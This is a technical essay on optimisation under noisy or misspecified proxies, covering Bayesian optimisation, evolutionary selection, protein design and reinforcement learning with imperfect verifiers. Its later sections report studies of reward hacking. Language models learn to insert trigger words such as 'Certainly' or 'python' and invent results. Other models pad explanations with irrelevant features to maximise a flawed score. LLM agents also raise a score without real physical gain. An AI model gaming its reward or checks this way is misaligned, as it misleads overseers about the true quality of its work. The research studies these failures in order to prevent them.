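At the end of a run, an optimiser must return one design. Picking the design with the best reading is subject to the winner's curse, because noise has probably inflated that reading. In Mia and colleagues' Hartmann runs with 5 per cent noise, the best reading exceeded the function's true maximum in most of the 99 searches, while the surrogate's estimate at its best design almost never did. On Ackley, where few readings fall near the peak, the best reading exceeded the maximum in only about five searches.

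If all 75 settings in an accelerator run were equally good, noise of 2 percentage points would make the best reading about 4.8 points too high. The step-limited Bayesian procedure of Leon and colleagues and the basic algorithm in Thomas and colleagues' paper still return the setting with the highest single reading. Thomas and colleagues also report a contest in which the combined method reached a best observed score of 0.992, against 0.850 for a professional food scientist. Both scores are the highest of a set of noisy panel ratings, so both are probably too high, and the bias would favour the side that tested more recipes.

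Correcting for the bias can change which design is chosen when some designs have more readings than others, as happens with adaptive repeats. Suppose designs average 5 with a spread of 2, and a single reading has an error of 2. Design A has one reading of 10, and design B has ten readings that average 9.5. The best estimate for A is halfway between 5 and 10, at 7.5. For B, the readings get 91 per cent of the weight, so the estimate is 9.1. An optimiser that recommends the design with the highest average picks A, although B is probably better.

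CMA-ES can also recommend the centre of its search distribution, which depends less on luck because no single reading determines it. Uchida and colleagues and Martin and Collins all judged their algorithms by this centre. *Confidence-based Ranking* judged most algorithms by the candidate they ranked first in each generation, and by that standard RA-CMA-ES looked erratic. The true error of its proposals jumped between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-1}$, and in one run it found the optimum but finished with something worse. The paper also criticises COCO, a widely used benchmark platform, for recording the best design an algorithm has ever tried. Such a record would still credit an algorithm that tried an excellent design but discarded it after an unlucky reading.

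### When the luckiest become the parents

A recommendation is made once, but an evolutionary algorithm selects candidates in every generation and builds the next generation from the winners. When noisy scores let candidates win by luck, selection can reduce the real variation that later selection depends on.

In a simple model, each generation has 100 designs. Each design is a copy of a randomly chosen parent with a standard normal amount added to its true value. The algorithm measures each design once, with additive normal noise, and the designs with the best measurements become the next parents. If we treat the population as roughly normal, we can calculate the steady gain in true value per generation.

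| Parents kept out of 100 | Gain without noise | Gain with noise of 5 | Real share of the variance in readings, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4% |

The harshest selection, which keeps only one parent, makes the fastest progress without noise but the slowest with it. All 100 offspring start from that parent's value, so the real differences among them come only from the latest change. These differences have a variance of 1, while the noise has a variance of 25, so the offspring with the best score is selected almost entirely by luck. With ten parents, real differences build up over the generations until their variance reaches about 4.6, which makes better offspring easier to identify.

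Taking more readings would also help the single-parent version. Averaging 25 readings of each design cuts the noise from 5 to 1 and raises the gain to about 1.8 per generation, but each generation then needs 2,500 readings. Keeping ten parents and reading each design once gains 1.5 per generation with only 100 readings.

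## Does it help the optimiser to see the intermediate values?

The optimisers compared so far received one number per design, but a laboratory usually has more. Ada recorded a conductance and an absorbance for every film before its software divided one by the other. With the peaked score $P=z-0.05z^2$, noise on $z$ moved the peak of the expected score from $z=10$ to $z=8$, and averaging the readings of $z$ before applying the formula moved it most of the way back. An optimiser that receives the intermediate values could make this correction itself, but it would no longer be a pure black-box method.

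### Separating the measurement from the formula

Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions*, study scores of the form

$$f(x)=g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ is unknown, expensive to evaluate and returns one or more values, and $g$ is a known formula that costs almost nothing to compute. For Ada, $h(x)$ would be the pair of conductance and absorbance, and $g$ the division. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits its surrogate to $f$ and ignores $h$. Astudillo and Frazier instead fit the surrogate to $h$. They use a Gaussian process, which predicts a normal distribution of values for every untried design.

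They choose the next design by its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, $f^*$, with any shortfall counted as zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;g(h(x))-f^*)\big].$$

The computer estimates this by simulation. It draws many possible values of $h(x)$ from the Gaussian process, puts each through $g$, subtracts $f^*$, replaces negative results with zero and averages.

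The benefit is easiest to see when $g$ discards information. Suppose the user wants to minimise $h(x)^2$, and the first two trials give $h(0)=-1$ and $h(1)=1$. Both scores are 1, so a surrogate fitted to the scores has no evidence of a lower score between the two points. But if $h$ is continuous, it must cross zero somewhere between them, where the score is 0, the lowest possible. In their noise-free experiments, Astudillo and Frazier matched the final result of standard methods with less than a quarter of the evaluations.

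Seeing the intermediate values has a second benefit when the readings are noisy. A Gaussian process fitted to readings of $z$ becomes more certain about $z$ as they accumulate, so in the peaked example its estimate of the best value approaches 10. The estimate from a surrogate fitted to the scores would approach 8. Under multiplicative noise, the optimiser can also model $z$ on a log scale, since $z$ is always positive. This wouldn't work for the peaked score, which is negative for $z$ above 20.

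Averaging readings on the log scale introduces a bias, though, because a lognormal factor with mean one has a median below one. If the factor's variance is 0.25, averaging the logs underestimates every $z$ by about 11 per cent, and an optimiser that doesn't correct for this will settle at about 11.2 instead of 10. This lowers the score by only 0.07, but taking more readings won't remove the loss.

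### Networks and cascades

A function network extends the idea to several unknown steps. Each intermediate value is a function of some of the settings and of earlier intermediate values, and each function gets its own Gaussian process. A test function called Dropwave shows why this can help:

$$z=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2},\qquad P=\frac{1+\cos(12z)}{2+0.5z^2}.$$

The score, plotted against $x_1$ and $x_2$, is a surface covered in circular ripples. The network splits it into a smooth cone and a curve in one variable, both of which are easier to learn.

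Knowing the correct network structure doesn't guarantee a faster search. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, compared ordinary Bayesian optimisation with MCBO, which models each step of the network. They scored each method from 0 to 1, rewarding both final improvement and early discovery. After 50 trials on the Dropwave function, MCBO scored 0.80 and the ordinary method 0.24. But the ordinary method scored higher on two other functions, Rosenbrock (0.76 to 0.52) and Alpine2 (0.40 to 0.09), even though MCBO had the correct network for both. They ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might narrow these gaps.

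Laboratory processes often form a simple chain, in which each stage works on the product of the one before. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, by Torresi and Friederich, describes stage $i$ with two equations:

$$h_i=f_i(x_i,h_{i-1})+\epsilon_i^{p},\qquad m_i=M_ih_i+\epsilon_i^{m}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the real state of the sample after stage $i$, $x_i$ are the settings of that stage, and $m_i$ is what the optimiser receives. The process noise $\epsilon_i^p$ is a real fluctuation in the sample, while the measurement noise $\epsilon_i^m$ affects only the reading. The matrix $M_i$ contains only zeros and ones and hides part of the state. For instance, a robot may measure a film's conductivity but not its microstructure, although both affect the next layer.

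In this cascade, an error in an early reading $m_1$ doesn't reach the final score, because the second stage works on the sample itself. In Ada's scoring chain, the software computes the score from the readings, so their errors do reach it. Seeing the intermediate values can therefore help the optimiser undo noise in Ada's chain, whereas in the cascade it mainly gives early information about a sample.

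Torresi and Friederich fit one Gaussian process per stage. Each model predicts the next measurement from the stage's settings and the previous measurement. To forecast the final score of a new design, the program draws possible first measurements, feeds each into the second model, and continues through the last stage. The spread of the final scores then includes the uncertainty from every stage.

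The acquisition function works backwards. For a two-stage process with best score $y^*$ so far, it starts with the ordinary expected improvement of a sample whose first measurement is known:

$$\alpha_2(x_2\mid m_1)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max(0,\,y-y^*)\big].$$

A sample that doesn't exist yet has no first measurement, so the method averages over the possible ones:

$$\alpha_1(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{E}_{m_1}\big[\alpha_2(x_2\mid m_1)\big].$$

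A longer chain needs one more layer of averaging per stage.

For example, suppose the best score so far is 10 and the first measurement is equally likely to be good or bad. After a good measurement, the final score will be 12 or 8 with equal probability, so the expected improvement is 1. After a bad one, it will be 9 or 5, so the expected improvement is 0. The expected improvement from a new sample is the average of these, 0.5. The optimiser will therefore finish a half-made sample with a good measurement before starting a new one, and set aside a half-made sample with a bad measurement in an inventory of unfinished samples. An ordinary optimiser would run the second stage every time. The method can also divide each expected improvement by the cost of the stage, but Torresi and Friederich found that treating all stages as equally costly generally worked better.

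### Is it the model or the early stopping?

They tested the method, MSBO, on artificial two-stage processes with four settings in the first stage, two intermediate values and two settings in the second stage. Each stage was a small neural network fitted to 2, 15 or 50 random points, and more points made the function more rugged. MSBO had the lowest regret in all nine combinations, with 20 runs each.

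MSBO is best compared with BOFN, a function-network method that used the same cascade of Gaussian processes but ran every sample to the end. BOFN also beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation throughout, which shows that modelling the intermediate values helps. MSBO did better still because it could stop and resume samples. These runs had no noise and no hidden values, so they show how much accurate intermediate values help.

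Torresi and Friederich hid half of each intermediate state in a three-stage process. Over ten runs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation and BOFN fell to the level of random search, while MSBO remained clearly better. The hidden values can't explain why the ordinary method failed, since it never uses intermediate values. The process was also harder than their fully visible three-stage test, with a first stage built from 50 random points instead of 15. BOFN failed even though it had the same partial measurements and the same kind of surrogate as MSBO, so the measurements seem to have been useful mainly for deciding which samples to abandon.

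The results on real chemical data also vary. In three of four tasks, MSBO found molecules in the best 1 per cent of the dataset with half the budget of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The fourth task was to find molecules with a low hydration free energy (the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water), with a simulated value as the intermediate measurement and the experimental value as the score. BOFN did worse on this task than ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which ignored the simulation. MSBO still did better than both, partly because it could run simulations that each used a fiftieth as much of the budget as an experiment.

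Another test added process noise to a two-stage process, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. Recommending the tried design with the highest predicted mean consistently gave better results than recommending the one with the best observed score, which is subject to the winner's curse. The gain was largest for MSBO, whose surrogate described the process most accurately. Torresi and Friederich judged the recommendations by their output without noise, so a different design may be best if the fluctuations continue in production.

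All the noise in these experiments was additive, and none of the reported results isolates measurement noise, so the experiments don't show how a cascade behaves when random factors multiply its intermediate readings.

### A noisy reading as an input

Measurement noise can mislead a cascade even when the final score is accurate. Suppose the true values of $z$ among the tried designs are normally distributed around 8 with a spread of 2, and each reading has an independent normal error with the same spread. The final score is exactly $z-0.05z^2$, which peaks at $z=10$.

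A reading of 12 comes, on average, from a true value of 10, because half of its distance from 8 is noise. With enough data, the second-stage model therefore predicts the highest score at a reading of 12. The first-stage model correctly predicts that a design with a true value of 12 will give readings of 12 on average. Together they lead the optimiser to choose a design with $z=12$, which scores 4.8 instead of 5. An ordinary surrogate fitted to the accurate final scores would lead it to $z=10$.

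Further trials near 12 would change the fit and might correct the mistake. A more direct remedy is to give the second-stage model the first-stage settings as well as the reading. Torresi and Friederich offer this option, which they call residual connections, but their stated purpose is to limit information loss when part of the state is hidden.

### When only the ranking signal is noisy

An optimiser may also use an easily computed intermediate score only to choose which designs receive a more demanding test. Khanna-Reiter and Grimm (2026) deliberately corrupted such a score in *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation*. Their method, SILO, searches for proteins with high "fitness", a desired property such as stability or binding strength. In each of ten rounds, it generates 480 variants with one to three mutations, ranks them with a proxy, and sends the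 top 128 to an "oracle", here a computer model used in place of laboratory tests. SILO then trains its generator to imitate the mutations that led to the 50 best oracle scores.

For the noise test, they replaced the usual learned proxy with the oracle's own values plus normal noise of standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(D_0)}\times10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(D_0)$ is the variance of fitness in the initial data and SNR is the chosen signal-to-noise setting. The settings of −5, −15 and −25 correspond to noise of about 3, 32 and 316 times the spread of the initial data. The oracle's scores stayed free of noise. The table gives the highest fitness found, averaged over five runs, for AAV (a viral shell protein used in gene therapy) and GFP (green fluorescent protein).

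| Method | AAV, noise 3× | AAV, noise 316× | GFP, noise 3× | GFP, noise 316× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO | 0.704 | 0.670 | 3.620 | 3.618 |
| ProSpero | 0.695 | 0.559 | 3.616 | 3.613 |
| PEX | 0.626 | 0.564 | 3.603 | 3.604 |
| AdaLead | 0.688 | 0.512 | 3.586 | 3.583 |

The starting proteins had a fitness of 0.500 for AAV and 3.572 for GFP. At the highest noise level, the ranking was practically random, but SILO kept most of its gain on AAV and nearly all of it on GFP.

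A rough calculation suggests why. If the fitness of the 480 variants were normally distributed, the best would lie about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 picked at random would lie about 2.6 above. A perfect ranking therefore improves on random picking by only 0.4 standard deviations per round, and the accurate oracle identifies the best of the tested variants either way. ProSpero and AdaLead probably lost more on AAV because they also use the proxy to guide how they generate candidates. On GFP, hardly any method lost anything, so the proxy can't have mattered much there.

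Khanna-Reiter and Grimm acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish robustness to noise in the oracle's scores. Such noise could do more damage to SILO, because it would imitate mutations that only seemed to succeed, and later tests might not correct the error.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

A model of the chain also contains assumptions about which values affect which. Causal Bayesian optimisation makes these explicit in a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The optimiser uses the graph to choose which variables to change and how far to rely on old observations. Huang and colleagues warn that a wrong graph can produce confident but biased expectations. For Ada's user, the graph might have an arrow from conductance to lifetime but none from the lithium salt to lifetime. The optimiser would then predict that conductance gained through the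 salt is as good for lifetime as conductance gained any other way, and the model couldn't represent the salt's direct harm however many films the robot made.

Huang and colleagues tested such errors on eight tasks by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow in the graph given to the optimiser, while leaving the real system unchanged. For each type of error, they compared 288 average scores (from six methods, eight tasks, two measures of success and three budgets) with the corresponding scores under the correct graph. Depending on the type of error, 52 to 54 per cent of the scores were worse, 26 to 27 per cent were better, and the rest were the same. With a small budget, a wrong graph may improve the search by accident, for instance by weakening an overconfident expectation, but Huang and colleagues don't conclude that a wrong graph can be preferable.

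These percentages are weak evidence, because the runs with wrong graphs were separate from those with correct ones. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't use the graph, so its results should have been about the same in both sets of runs. But on the ecology task with 100 trials, it scored 0.80 in the main benchmark and 0.16 in the stress test. Some of the changes in the other methods' results may have the same unknown cause. Huang and colleagues call the percentages coarse indicators.

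Comparisons within the stress test avoid this problem. On the simplest task, a chain $X\to Z\to Y$, a method called CoCaBO scored 0.68 when the graph had a false extra arrow and 0.28 when it had a reversed one. The order was the opposite for another method, cCBO, which scored 0.57 with the extra arrow and 0.83 with the reversed one. The assumed structure affects the search, but the damage from an error depends on how the method uses the graph.

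In a further test, a variable that influences several others was hidden. With 100 trials, the original causal method dropped from 0.81 to 0.70 on one task and rose from 0.51 to 0.54 on another. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Readings that expose a false gain

In the experiments described so far, the final score was also the goal. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the two differ. Language-model agents ran three kinds of simulated optical experiment: shaping a laser beam, reconstructing a surface from projected light patterns, and measuring light waves by interference. The agents received a performance score, which corresponds to $P$. The experimenters also computed the physical performance, which corresponds to $V$, by comparison with a hidden reference.

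Some agents received only the score. Others also received "residuals", each measuring how far the experiment departs from one physical condition. In beam shaping, for example, the score didn't fully count light outside the target region, so it could rise while more light missed the target. A separate residual measured this stray light. The agents could compute all residuals from the observations, without the hidden reference.

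Xu and colleagues counted the decisions after which the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance but the physical performance did not improve.

| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise an immediate rise in the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

Raising the score less often would lower this rate, but it doesn't fully explain the reduction. On 270 separate test problems, agents with residuals reached the physical target and stayed above it in 75.8 per cent of cases, compared with between 33.9 and 60.1 per cent for four other strategies. One of the four was guided by the score alone. Another received numbers that looked like residuals but had no connection to the experiment, so extra feedback wasn't enough on its own.

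The form of the information mattered too. In a separate comparison, false gains made up 39.5 per cent of decisions with the score alone, 11.6 per cent when the agent also received the sum of all violations, and 2.3 per cent with the separate residuals. The agent can tell from the sum that some condition is violated, but not which one.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the residuals rather than from the language model. A fixed rule that chose actions from the same residuals used only 0.9 percentage points more of the budget than the agents overall, and slightly less in familiar conditions. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, which treats physical requirements as limits on the search, also matched the agents' budget use in familiar conditions. Astudillo and Frazier's framework includes this method as a special case where $g$ returns the score if every requirement holds and minus infinity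 otherwise. The agents' final physical performance was lower than that of the stronger algorithms by 1.2 to 2.0 per cent of the full scale.

### How much weight should an intermediate value get?

Suppose an optimiser has two independent estimates of a design's score. The direct reading has a typical error of 1, and a forecast from the intermediate value has a typical error of 3. The best combination gives the forecast a weight of 10 per cent, which lowers the error to 0.95. If the optimiser gives both equal weight, the error rises to 1.58, which is worse than using the direct reading alone.

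With the errors reversed, the forecast from $z$ is more accurate than the direct measurement, and adding it reduces the error from 3 to 0.95. Seeing $z$ therefore helps most when the intermediate value is precise, the final score is noisy or resource-intensive to measure, and the model estimates both errors fairly accurately. It can do harm when the optimiser underestimates the noise in $z$ or assumes the wrong relationship between $z$ and the score. The wrong relationship is harder to correct because repeated readings of $z$ don't fix it.

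For a misspecified proxy, the choice of intermediate values matters more than their precision. Xu and colleagues' residuals worked because they measured conditions that the score left out. Ada's conductance and absorbance only help an optimiser find the highest pseudomobility sooner, since neither measures how long a film will last. Measuring how much moisture the film absorbs could help the optimiser detect the problem with the lithium salt, but only a user who already suspects that moisture shortens the film's life would think to add that measurement.

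## Does tolerance to random noise carry over to a systematically wrong proxy?

Someone who has watched an optimiser succeed in a noise test might argue as follows:

1. The optimiser still finds good designs when random errors corrupt its scores.
2. A wrong proxy affects the optimiser in the same way as random errors.
3. Therefore the optimiser will still find good designs when its proxy is wrong.

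The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on its premises. An experiment can establish premise 1 for a given optimiser, noise level and budget. Premise 2 is about the proxy's own errors, and a noise test gives no information about those because the experimenter chose the noise.

Much of the evidence on premise 2 comes from training language models against imperfect checkers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Researchers can make the verifier err at random or according to a rule, then measure the model's true accuracy. RLVR resembles black-box search in that the verifier supplies only scores. However, its results carry over only partly to design problems, because it uses policy-gradient training,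 which adjusts the model over many steps and questions rather than searching for one best design.

### When a noisy verifier does little harm

Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are otherwise random, a model that answers a share $a$ of questions correctly receives an average reward of

$$\rho^+(1-a)+(1-\rho^-)a=\rho^++Ja,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

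*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses this factor $J$ to organise results from a survey of 58 studies. If both error rates are 20 per cent, $J$ is 0.6, and raising accuracy from 40 to 50 per cent raises the average reward from 0.44 to 0.50. As long as $J$ is positive, reward and accuracy rise and fall together. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors then change the speed of learning but not where it ends. If $J$ is zero, there should be no systematic learning, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy should fall.

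Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested tolerance to noise on short Python exercises. The language model Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and each program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. Each time an exercise came up, the experimenters either inverted every test result for all 16 programs, with probability $p$, or left all the results unchanged. They judged the trained models by the correct test results.

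Averaged over two late checkpoints, performance fell by less than 1 percentage point at noise rates up to 20 per cent and by about 2 points at 30 per cent. It fell sharply at higher rates. The best score in a run averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.817 at 40 per cent noise and 0.599 at 50 per cent.

Inverting a whole group of results exactly reverses the comparison between its programs. If each group is inverted with probability $p$, the average update therefore keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2p$, which leaves 60 per cent of its full strength at $p=0.2$. (This ignores the training algorithm's limits on the size of each update.) Flipping results for individual programs or tests instead scrambles the order within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of results this way, the best scores of their two main models fell by 3 to 5 points, compared with at most 1 point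 for whole-group flips at the same rate. Most of these comparisons come from only one or two runs.

The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. At 20 per cent noise, the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". Tolerance also varies between models. Lv and colleagues, in a study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions when training Qwen2.5-7B. The model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

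Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with language-model judges, whose errors need not be random. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the true score then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of the results they should have accepted. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judge's scores and the true scores came from different exercises, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model exploited the judge. But the formula for random errors doesn't predict that reward will rise while accuracy falls.

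### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific errors in an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They call an error systematic if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it depends on the question or the answer, and random if it doesn't. The table shows how often two models answered new sums correctly after training. Both started at around 20 per cent.

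| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
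| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic rejections did about as little harm as random noise, because the models learned to use another format. The systematic acceptances did more harm. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they had nothing left to learn from once every answer earned the full reward. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result.

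The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the triggering behaviour and whether that behaviour was associated with right or wrong answers. They measured this association by the "conditional advantage", the average amount by which answers containing a phrase outscored the other answers to the same question under the exact verifier, in units of the group's standard deviation.

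OLMo was trained separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. "Reason step by" was in 12.8 per cent of the initial answers and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and the true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was in only 5.9 per cent of the initial answers. The model learned to solve the sums without it, and the true reward reached 0.89. With "to the result" and "add the first", two phrases associated with correct answers, the true reward levelled off at 0.68 and 0.72 respectively.

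Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such errors make the reward rise while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right answer, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and $q$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up by a fifth, but the share of right answers falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In general, correctness falls whenever

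$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change during training.

They identify two mechanisms that can raise $q$. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, the changes that turn rejected answers into right ones may also favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. With random errors, in contrast, no shared feature distinguishes the wrong answers that the verifier accepts from those it rejects, and $q$ falls whenever accuracy rises.

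### Corrupting one stage of a reward pipeline

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares random and systematic errors on the same task, using an exact measure of the true objective. The task uses authorisation rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each case has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations, and there are 124,416 possible cases. A 4-billion-parameter language model receives a case, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

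A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and no others. Because a computer can go through all the cases, it can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the others take. The precision of an explanation is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one such reason, and its recall is the largest share of any one reason that it covers. The true reward is

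$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision word.

This is a scoring chain like Ada's, with the text as the design, the extracted list of cited features as the measurement, and precision and recall as the intermediate values. Each degraded verifier changes one part of the chain. *Extraction noise* flips each feature between "cited" and "not cited" with a fixed probability. The *sufficiency proxy* leaves the list intact but changes the formula, so the score depends only on how far the cited features determine the decision. Citing irrelevant features then doesn't lower the score, and citing all ten always gets the maximum. During training, the experimenters also computed every explanation's exact score but never gave it to the model.

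Before training began, each verifier was audited on prepared texts that ranged from faithful explanations to ones that cite every feature. The *selection error* is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two texts the higher score when their true rewards differ, with tied scores counting as half. The *gap sign* is the sign of the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is "optimistic" if this gap is positive and "pessimistic" if it is negative.

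All runs started from a model with a true reward of 0.731 and lasted 150 steps. The last column gives the true reward on 96 new cases, with two values where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
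| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Noise of 15 per cent was about as harmful as the sufficiency proxy, judged by final true reward alone. But 15 per cent is the probability of flipping each feature. With ten features, the probability of at least one flip is $1-0.85^{10}$, so the noise corrupted about 80 per cent of the explanations.

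The noise didn't change which explanation was best. If a case has a single minimal reason, citing a relevant feature still raises the expected score and citing an irrelevant one still lowers it. But slower learning can't fully explain the loss, since the model ended below its starting point. One likely cause is that noise gives different scores to equally good explanations. When the exact verifier gave all eight explanations in a group the same score, it produced no update, but the noisy verifier could still push the model in a random direction.

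With the sufficiency proxy, the model cited more features over time in both runs, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three were relevant. Its proxy score was 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55. On the new cases in the first run, the proxy score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The 15 per cent noise didn't produce such padding, and the noisy scores were lower than the true rewards. A user who saw only the scores would therefore have had some reason to worry about the noisy run but not the sufficiency run.

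Some systematic errors did almost no harm. When one rule was missing from the verifier's copy, its scores in one run were about 0.38 too low on average, but the model finished as well as under exact rewards. The verifier still ranked most explanations correctly, and the training compares explanations only within a group. Merging similar features was harmless in one run, but in the other it lowered final performance by 0.065, slightly more than the limit of 0.05 that Arunkumar and colleagues set for "harmless". A systematically wrong proxy may therefore be more or less harmful than random noise, so Premise 2 can fail in either direction.

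The verifier that checked only the decision word failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation contained the right word, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

### How far the audit predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues fit the loss of true reward, relative to training with the exact verifier, as

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that changed the model. The coefficient $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic verifier does about 2.3 times as much damage for the same $su$.

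This ratio depends heavily on the factor $u$. The sufficiency proxy and 15 per cent noise have similar selection errors and caused similar total damage (0.204 and 0.232 for the proxy, 0.193 and 0.223 for the noise). The proxy looks worse in the fit because only 55 and 66 per cent of its steps changed the model, while all of the steps under noise did. The fit was also made after these runs had finished.

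They then repeated the experiment with new software and varied the model, the numerical precision and other settings. The sufficiency proxy caused damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 across the ten runs against an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. In the two new runs that matched the original set-up most closely, the proxy caused damage of 0.083 and 0.093, while 15 per cent noise caused only 0.018 and 0.012. This is better evidence that the proxy is worse than noise with a similar selection error. The ratio of the coefficients was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the ratio remains very uncertain.

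The tolerance to noise also depended on the training settings. With an earlier recipe, the true reward under 15 per cent noise collapsed to 0.083, and even with the exact verifier, one run fell to 0.401. Both figures come from small tests of eight cases. The earlier recipe didn't clip the gradient, so there was no cap on the size of an update. It also used twice the learning rate and half the group size, so the missing clipping may not be the only cause. Whether Premise 1 is true of a method can therefore depend on the training settings.

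Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring the selection error before training, adding a precision term to scores that reward sufficiency or recall, and choosing a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one if neither is exact. Measuring the error takes few resources, but it requires the true reward of the test texts, so a user who has only the proxy can't do it. The results also cover a narrow range of conditions. No trained model had more than 4 billion parameters, and several of the original results come from single runs. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on nine real authorisation policies and tested on five others, the task was so easy that no verifier caused measurable damage.

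### A wrong simulator with no random noise

In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) studies the design of genetic circuits, a case closer to black-box design. A genetic circuit makes a living cell carry out a logical operation, such as producing a signal only when two chemicals are present. The designer builds the circuit from gates chosen from a library of measured parts. The gates are genes whose products switch other genes off. A simulator that needs little computation predicts the circuit's average output and scores how far the "on" signal lies above the "off" signal.

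The user may care about other properties. Four reference measures score the quality of the signal across individual cells, the separation between "on" and "off" cells, the burden on the cell's growth, and the speed of response. These references play the part of the true objective $V$. *Fidelity regret* is the loss from choosing the design with the best cheap score:

$$\text{Reg}=\max_d s_{\text{ref}}(d)-s_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{cheap}}).$$

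This is the true regret of an optimiser that maximises its proxy perfectly. Flynn divides it by the difference between the best and worst reference scores, so that 0 is the best possible choice and 1 the worst.

He computed it exactly for 21,362 designs with three or four gates from five libraries. Over 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference, the mean regret was 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only 6. Picking designs at random would give about 0.54 on average, so the proxy score is somewhat informative, but how much depends on the reference. The typical choice was better than about 93 per cent of designs on signal quality and about 55 per cent on growth burden. For a yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 on signal quality and 0.801 on growth burden, because the proxy's simulator doesn't model the load that a circuit places on the cell.

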